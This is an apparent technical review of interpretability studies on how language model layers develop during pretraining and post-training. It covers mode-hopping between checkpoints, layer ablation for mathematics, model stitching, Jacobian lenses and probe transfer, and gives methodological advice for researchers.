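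None of these runs includes a more important control, which would slow the queries and keys by the same factor in the lower half of the layers, or in all of them. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on slowing the upper layers specifically. The gain is also smaller at larger scale. In a 700-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, perplexity fell by 0.13 and the saving in tokens was about 8 per cent.

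Still, the experiment shows that two models can predict text almost equally well while relying on their layers very differently. Zhu and colleagues set the queries or keys in the upper layers to zero, which makes attention in those layers uniform. At the end of training, this raised perplexity by 146 in the baseline but by only 17 in the modified model. At 3 per cent of training, it raised perplexity by 82 in the baseline and 0.35 in the modified model. The 0.35 is unsurprising because the modified model's upper query and key matrices had hardly learned anything yet.

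The benefit also depends on architecture. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, slowing the upper queries and keys improved perplexity by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the difference to the MLP:

```
GPT-style: W_out · φ( W_in x )
gated:     W_out · [ ψ( W_gate x ) × W_up x ]
```

The functions φ and ψ are simple nonlinearities, and the cross means multiplication entry by entry. A gated MLP multiplies two signals that both start small, so it adds less to the residual stream early in training. At 3 per cent of training, gated MLPs in the upper half of the model added less than half as much as the GPT-style ones. Replacing only the MLP in the GPT-style model with a gated version cut the benefit from 0.59 to 0.11 for one version and 0.05 for another.

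Their theoretical analysis connects the two results. For a single update, it limits the growth of attention scores that come from features still in flux to

```
growth ≤ constant × learning rate × R²
```

where R is the squared size of those features in the incoming states. Dividing the learning rate by four or halving R lowers this limit equally. This is only an upper limit for one step, and it holds under an assumption about the query and key matrices that the researchers checked at one checkpoint. It makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish how much the scores actually grow. Pythia has ungated MLPs and Amber has gated ones, so their upper layers may specialise at different times even apart from differences in data and schedule.

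### Behaviour that switches between checkpoints

Even within one run, a change between two checkpoints may not last. In the May 2026 blog post *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested many checkpoints of two fully open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. In one task, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

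Wen and colleagues found similar switches, which they call "mode-hopping", when they reversed the labels in sentiment examples or asked questions with a tempting wrong answer. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets rose smoothly in the same models, so general noise in the evaluations isn't a good explanation. A single further update hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

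They propose that shallow and general solutions compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they could hold the model to either behaviour on the sums task by continuing training on selected data. This supports a role for the data but doesn't establish that the two behaviours come from separate circuits, because the evidence concerns only the model's answers. A fairly small internal change can also reverse an answer. If the logit of 8 leads that of 4 by 1.5 at one checkpoint and trails it by 1.5 at the next, the probability of 8, counting only those two answers, drops from 0.82 to 0.18.

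The switches make it risky to date a change from a few checkpoints. Suppose a behaviour is present at a random 70 per cent of checkpoints throughout a run. If a study tests only two checkpoints, there is a 21 per cent chance that the behaviour is present only at the later one, which would look like learning, and the same chance that it is present only at the earlier one, which would look like forgetting. Testing more prompts at each checkpoint wouldn't help, because the variation is between checkpoints.

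Averages over many texts and layers are probably less affected by this problem, as the smooth curves on ordinary datasets suggest. Claims about a particular mechanism at a particular step, however, need support from neighbouring checkpoints or other runs. Pythia-160M's early preference for the wrong name has such support, since it also appeared in nine other runs. For OLMo3, removing or patching the same layers at 2.17, 2.19 and 2.21 trillion tokens would show whether the model relies on different layers when its answers switch.

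## What do the findings mean for studying a finished model?

Most models in use have gone through post-training, which turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant or a reasoning system. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses, and continues with training on preferences or reinforcement learning. The results from pretraining would not apply to these models if post-training rearranged the layers. The evidence so far suggests that tasks tend to depend most on the same layers after post-training as before, but that the way the model uses its layers can change.

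### Critical layers for mathematics

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) removed one layer at a time from four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The four versions were the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one distilled from a teacher model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models wrote out solutions to grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder mathematics problems (MATH500).

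The models couldn't write coherent text without their earliest layers. Among the other layers, removing layer 23 did the most damage to mathematical reasoning in the Qwen models, and removing layer 15 or 18 did the most in the Llama models. Accuracy fell by 60 to 80 per cent, and the same layers mattered most before and after post-training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest falls were only 10 to 30 per cent. Nepal and colleagues concluded that factual recall has no critical layers, but the abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, mentions only "relatively smaller drops".

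Part of this contrast may come from the length of the answers. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 98 per cent of the time with one layer removed and 90 per cent of the time with a different layer removed. For a one-step answer, the gap is 8 percentage points. For a ten-step solution that needs every step to be right, accuracy is 82 per cent in the first case and 35 per cent in the second, a gap of 47 points.

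"Reasoning" may also be too broad a term for what these layers do. The Qwen base model without layer 23 still set out the right steps in a sample answer about reading speed, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 calculated 20/8 as 4. These are single examples, but the errors look more like failures of arithmetic than of planning.

The experiments show that the critical layers were already critical at the end of pretraining. They don't show when those layers became critical, because Nepal and colleagues tested no earlier checkpoints. They also don't show that the layers still do the same computation. Layers' writes become more linear during fine-tuning, which is one sign that computations do change.

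### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base and post-trained models on whether a person or an AI had written a German text. To find where post-training made a difference, Laubrock used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of checkpoint A to the upper layers of checkpoint B:

```
h_l    = layers 1 to l of A, applied to the text
output = layers l+1 to L of B, applied to h_l
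```

The embedding comes from A, and the final normalisation and unembedding come from B. Stitching two unrelated networks would require a fitted adapter to translate between their states, but the SFT model had started from the base model's weights, so Laubrock passed the residual stream on unchanged. Every stitched model still predicted ordinary text well, which is evidence that the parts fit together. CKA between the two checkpoints' states for the text was at least 0.97, but this is weaker evidence because CKA ignores rotation.

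The score, d′, measures how well a model's preference for the answer "AI" separates AI texts from human ones:

```
d' = √2 · z(AUC)
```

AUC is the chance that the preference is stronger for a random AI text than for a random human one, and z converts this chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the model tends to order the texts the wrong way round. For summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus 1.5 8B, which has 32 layers, gave these results:

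| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | 62% |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | 49% |
| Base | SFT | +0.59 | 66% |
| SFT | Base | −0.50 | 36% |

The first 8 layers determined the outcome, although the remaining three quarters came from the other checkpoint. If SFT had changed only how the last layers turn a finished judgement into an answer, the upper layers would have determined the outcome.

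Both stitched models score outside the range of the two originals, so stitching itself may have affected the scores. As a control, Laubrock tested stitched models from the same checkpoints on a task that SFT had changed little, judging whether factual statements were true. The original models scored 1.37 and 1.60, and no stitched model scored more than 0.02 outside this range, so stitching doesn't generally disrupt judgements. However, the authorship scores are close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock notes that a proper control would be a near-chance task that SFT had left unchanged.

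The decisive layers also vary by task. On short chat messages, the first 8 base layers again restored the base model's score, but it took the first 16 SFT layers to produce the SFT model's score. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the base model put true and false statements in the wrong order, and SFT corrected this almost perfectly. The decisive layers for this task were mainly 9 to 16.

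Laubrock then exchanged states between the two checkpoints at selected tokens. At layer 16, exchanging the states of the question and answer cue, which followed the textbook summary, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. Exchanging the states of the summary changed almost nothing. By that depth, the two models differed mainly in how the later tokens had taken up information from the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states of the text also contributed to the difference.

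Nepal and colleagues found that written mathematics depends on the same layers after post-training. Laubrock found that base and SFT versions of the same layers aren't interchangeable, even when the text's representation has changed little. Both can be true of one layer, because it might be essential before and after post-training but do something different. One could test this by putting the base model's layer 23 into a post-trained Qwen model. If accuracy on mathematics stayed the same, the base layer would still do what mathematics requires in the post-trained model.

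### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers use the same directions as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead estimate how the remaining layers respond to a state. They calculate the Jacobian that relates a small change in the state at token t to the resulting change in the final state, at the same token and at every later one, and average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

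```
J_l = average of  ∂h_L(t') / ∂h_l(t)   over prompts, t, and t' ≥ t
p_l = softmax( W_U · LN_f(J_l h_l) )
```

If J_l is the identity matrix, the method is the same as the ordinary logit lens. It trains nothing to match the model's output, so it is closer to a frozen-model method than to the tuned lens, although J_l depends on the prompts. Unlike the first-order jet lens, it doesn't use the final state of the text under study, so it can't give the right token merely because later layers have computed it.

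The lens's top tokens are words that the state tends to make the model say now or later, not necessarily the next token it predicts. When Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens gave "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens's output was noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and it switched to the predicted next token in the last few.

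Averaging can also hide an effect. If a change in a state raises a token's logit by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is 0, even though the change affects the logit in every context. Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that the Jacobians of different prompts differ more when they span more layers. Across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2 per cent of the time. Across the same distance, it still recovered "Italy" from a riddle about a country shaped like a boot, so a lens can lose most of a state and still detect particular concepts.

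Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, calculated a limit for every lens that uses one fixed direction per token at each layer. For each context, they found the direction in which a change in the state most raises the token's logit. If κ is the average cosine similarity between these directions across contexts, then

```
best average cosine of any fixed direction = √κ
```

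For OLMo3-7B the limit is 0.35 at mid-depth, an angle of about 70 degrees. After layer 16 of 32, the Jacobian lens was on average 77 degrees from the reference directions and the logit lens 75 degrees, so by this test the Jacobian lens was no better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Jacobian lens, because it also averages over effects on later tokens, while the reference directions reflect only effects on the current token.

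Gu and colleagues propose running each state through the model's remaining layers while limiting how much those layers can draw from earlier tokens. With one round of attention allowed, the average cosine at mid-depth is 0.97. Such close agreement is easier to reach because the method repeats much of the later computation. For the same reason, the method can't be used to tell when the model reached an answer, and neither can the first-order jet lens. Gu and colleagues also report that the logit lens becomes less faithful over training, which fits the growing jump at the last layer.

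### When can an instrument move to another checkpoint?

A lens or probe made for one checkpoint may give misleading results at another. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied a Jacobian lens estimated on the Olmo-3-7B base model, without refitting it, to the checkpoints after SFT, after preference training (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. The models processed written additions such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10", and Dalton recorded the lens's rank for the correct next token at layer 23, just before the carried 1 and just before the result.

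The lens still needs a decoder (the final normalisation and unembedding). Dalton tried both the checkpoint's own decoder and the base model's. The table gives the median rank over 30 cases, where 1 is best.

| Checkpoint | Carry, own decoder | Carry, base decoder | Result, own decoder | Result, base decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

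After post-training, the carry is still easy to read from layer 23 with the base model's lens and decoder. It seems to have been erased when each checkpoint's own decoder is used, but the poor ranks come from combining the base model's lens with a later decoder. A check just before the result would have missed the problem, because both decoders work well there.

The base decoder keeps the comparison constant, but it also hides any change in the unembedding. When He and colleagues applied the final unembedding to early checkpoints, they faced the same trade-off. Because Dalton didn't refit the lens, we can't tell whether a new one would work with the later decoders. The 30 cases are also atypical, because Dalton chose them for their strong influence on the text that followed.

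Laubrock tested how well linear probes transfer between base and post-trained models by measuring how far d′ fell compared with a probe trained on the checkpoint under test. The average drop was at most 0.15 at any depth for the tokens of the text, but 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers for the last token before the answer. The same probe method can therefore transfer well at one token and poorly at another in the same layer. Many of the probes at the text tokens had the highest possible score, which could hide small drops. However, most of those for the short chat messages scored below the maximum, and the largest drop there was still only 0.16.

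Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this mismatch, but each probe can then use a different direction. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes trained to detect whether statements are true had an error of 0.286 after 10,000 steps of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. The error fell again after post-training. This shows that truth became easier to read, but its direction may also have changed. Testing an old probe alongside a new one would help show whether it did. If only the new one works, the information has probably moved. If neither works, the information may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

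### The task and the scoring method change which layers look important

Multiple-choice tests can be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, or by having the model write its answer. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both ways on MMLU and found that the probabilities depend mostly on early layers, while written answers also depend on middle and later ones. Both methods used the same benchmark, so different questions can't explain the difference in results.

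The table gives results for individual tasks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and in key-value retrieval, it returns the value paired with a given key.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Layers whose removal hurts most | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early | 30 points |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | First few | 80 points |
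| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | Probabilities | First two, with smaller falls at 8 and 10 | 60 points |
| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Probabilities | Early and middle | 6 points |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | Written answer | Early and middle | 60 points or more |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 points |

MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, but the largest fall for Llama-3.1-8B is about ten times greater on GSM8K. The tests differ in their problems as well as their scoring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. But it suggests that the critical layers found by Nepal and colleagues may matter partly because the models had to write out their solutions.

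The paper also concludes that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over depth. This can be consistent with the finding that layer importance survives post-training, because the most important layers can stay the same while the damage from removing them changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distilled version was slightly more robust to the removal of deep layers, but both versions still depended heavily on early and middle ones.

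### Choosing a layer to read

The best layer to study depends on what a researcher wants to know. The middle layers are a reasonable place to start when using the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that the model may mention later. Later layers are more suitable for studying next-token prediction. The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer when studying how post-training affects a judgement, and Laubrock's results support making separate comparisons at the text, the question and the answer cue.

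Relative depth is only a rough guide across model families. Layer 23 is about four fifths of the way up the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B, while the critical layers of Llama-3.1-8B are near the middle. It is safer to test a range of layers in each model, choose one using part of the data, and report its score on the rest. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 4 points better than average by chance.

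### Checking an instrument at each checkpoint

Before comparing checkpoints, a researcher should test the measurement method at each one on cases where the answer is known, using the same layers and tokens as in the main study. A lens should be tested with both the checkpoint's own decoder and one kept fixed across checkpoints. If the two give different results, as they did for the carry in Olmo-3, a change in rank is not yet evidence that the state has changed.

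Wang and Reid accept a lens if it ranks a known concept far better than chance and if changing the state along the lens's direction for that concept changes the model's behaviour as predicted. Overall agreement with the model's output is not enough to accept or reject a lens, since the lens that recovered "Italy" would have failed a test of agreement.

### Claiming that a layer has a role

A claim about a layer's role should distinguish what the layer's state contains from what later layers use. Dalton's probes recovered carries about equally well after SFT and after reinforcement learning, so the layer's state contains the carry. But when Dalton replaced states at layer 27 with those from a problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 controlled pairs gave the complete answer that the new carry implied. There is no reliable evidence that the model uses the carry in that form. The failed intervention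 doesn't show that the model ignores the carry, because the information may be spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton replaced.

To show that a layer is important, researchers need to remove it, because similarity between layers is a poor predictor of which ones the model can do without. They should also test other layers, use more than one scoring method, and include a control task with similar difficulty and answer length. Removing parts of the layer separately is also useful. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the drop in performance from removing layer 18 came almost entirely from the MLP, and removing a single attention head in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points.

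For Qwen-2.5-7B, the evidence supports only the claim that removing layer 23 severely impairs written mathematics in the base model and in three post-trained versions. Calling it a reasoning layer would also require showing that removing it impairs long written arguments without arithmetic, and that it does much less harm to equally long answers that require no reasoning.
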